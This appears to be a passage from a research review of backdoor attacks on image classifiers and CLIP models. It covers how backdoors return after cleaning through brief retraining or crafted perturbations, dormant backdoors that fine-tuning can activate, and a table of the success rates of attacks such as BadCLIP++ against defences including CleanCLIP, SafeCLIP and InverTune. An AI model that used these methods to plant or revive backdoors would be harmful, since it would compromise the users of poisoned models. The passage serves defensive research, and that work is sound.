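$$\theta'=\theta+\rho\,\frac{\theta_b-\theta}{\|\theta_b-\theta\|_2}$$

where $\theta_b$ are the backdoored weights, $\theta$ the current ones, and $\rho$ the distance to go back. At $\theta'$ the backdoor is stronger than at $\theta$, so the gradient keeps pushing the model away even when the trigger has already stopped working at $\theta$. The method needs only reconstructed triggers. After the extra training, average attack success rates ranged from 0.95% to 7.48% across the six combinations of dataset, network and poisoning rate in the main results, at a cost of a few points of clean accuracy.

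An attacker can't usually retrain a defender's model, though poisoning the data used in a later round of fine-tuning would have the same effect. So Min and colleagues also tried to revive the backdoor without changing the cleaned model, by adding a small perturbation to each triggered image. This raised the attack success rate by an average of 66.13 percentage points. They say the attack needs only queries to the model, but they derived the perturbations from a retrained copy of the cleaned model, so an attacker would first need its weights. Perturbations made for one defence worked on 32.1% of triggered images when the defender had used a different one.

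None of the CLIP studies described here retrained a cleaned model on a few triggered pairs to see how fast the backdoor returned, so the question is still open for CLIP. The classifier results give some reason for concern about InverTune, and about TBAR when used with DECREE, because both rely on reconstructed triggers. InverTune also changes only selected neurons, for 200 steps, which may leave the model close to its backdoored state. But it trains the model to respond to a triggered image as it would to the clean version, much like the method that worked in the classifier tests.

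Chen and colleagues describe a related threat, *Dormant Backdoor* (2026), in which a backdoor in a pre-trained model stays inactive until a user fine-tunes the model. A low attack success rate before fine-tuning is weak evidence that a model is free of this backdoor, and fine-tuning as a defence might even activate it.

### Who has tested what

In the table, "in general" means the attack targeted a signal or procedure that the defence shares with other defences. ASR is the attack success rate after the defence is applied.

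| Defence | Attack | Aimed at this defence? | Who ran the test | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CASCADE | Optimised trigger, varied captions | Yes | Chen and colleagues, its inventors | AUROC down to 0.9385, ASR up to 11.03% |
| CleanCLIP | BadCLIP, BadCLIP++ | In general | *BadCLIP++*, the attack's inventors | ASR 89.60% and 99.98% |
| CleanerCLIP | BadCLIP++ | In general | *BadCLIP++* | ASR 96.32% |
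| UBT | BadCLIP++ | In general, through its similarity filter | *BadCLIP++* | ASR 98.67%, attacker's access not stated |
| ABL | BadCLIP++ | In general, through its similarity filter | *BadCLIP++* | ASR 99.91%, apparently without gradient ascent |
| RoCLIP | BadCLIP++ | No | *BadCLIP++* | ASR 97.05% |
| SafeCLIP | BadCLIP++ | In general, through image-caption mismatch | *BadCLIP++* | ASR 0.37%, clean accuracy 15.21% |
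| DECREE | BadCLIP++ | No | *BadCLIP++* | Flagged 10% of backdoored models |
| InverTune | BadCLIP with a whole-image trigger | Partly, to test a suspected weakness | Wang and colleagues, inventors of the rival defence GARD | ASR 72.62%, after a wrong guess at the target |
| TBAR | None in these studies | – | – | Untested |
| Five defences for ordinary classifiers | Brief retraining on triggered images | In general | Min and colleagues | The backdoor returned after all five |
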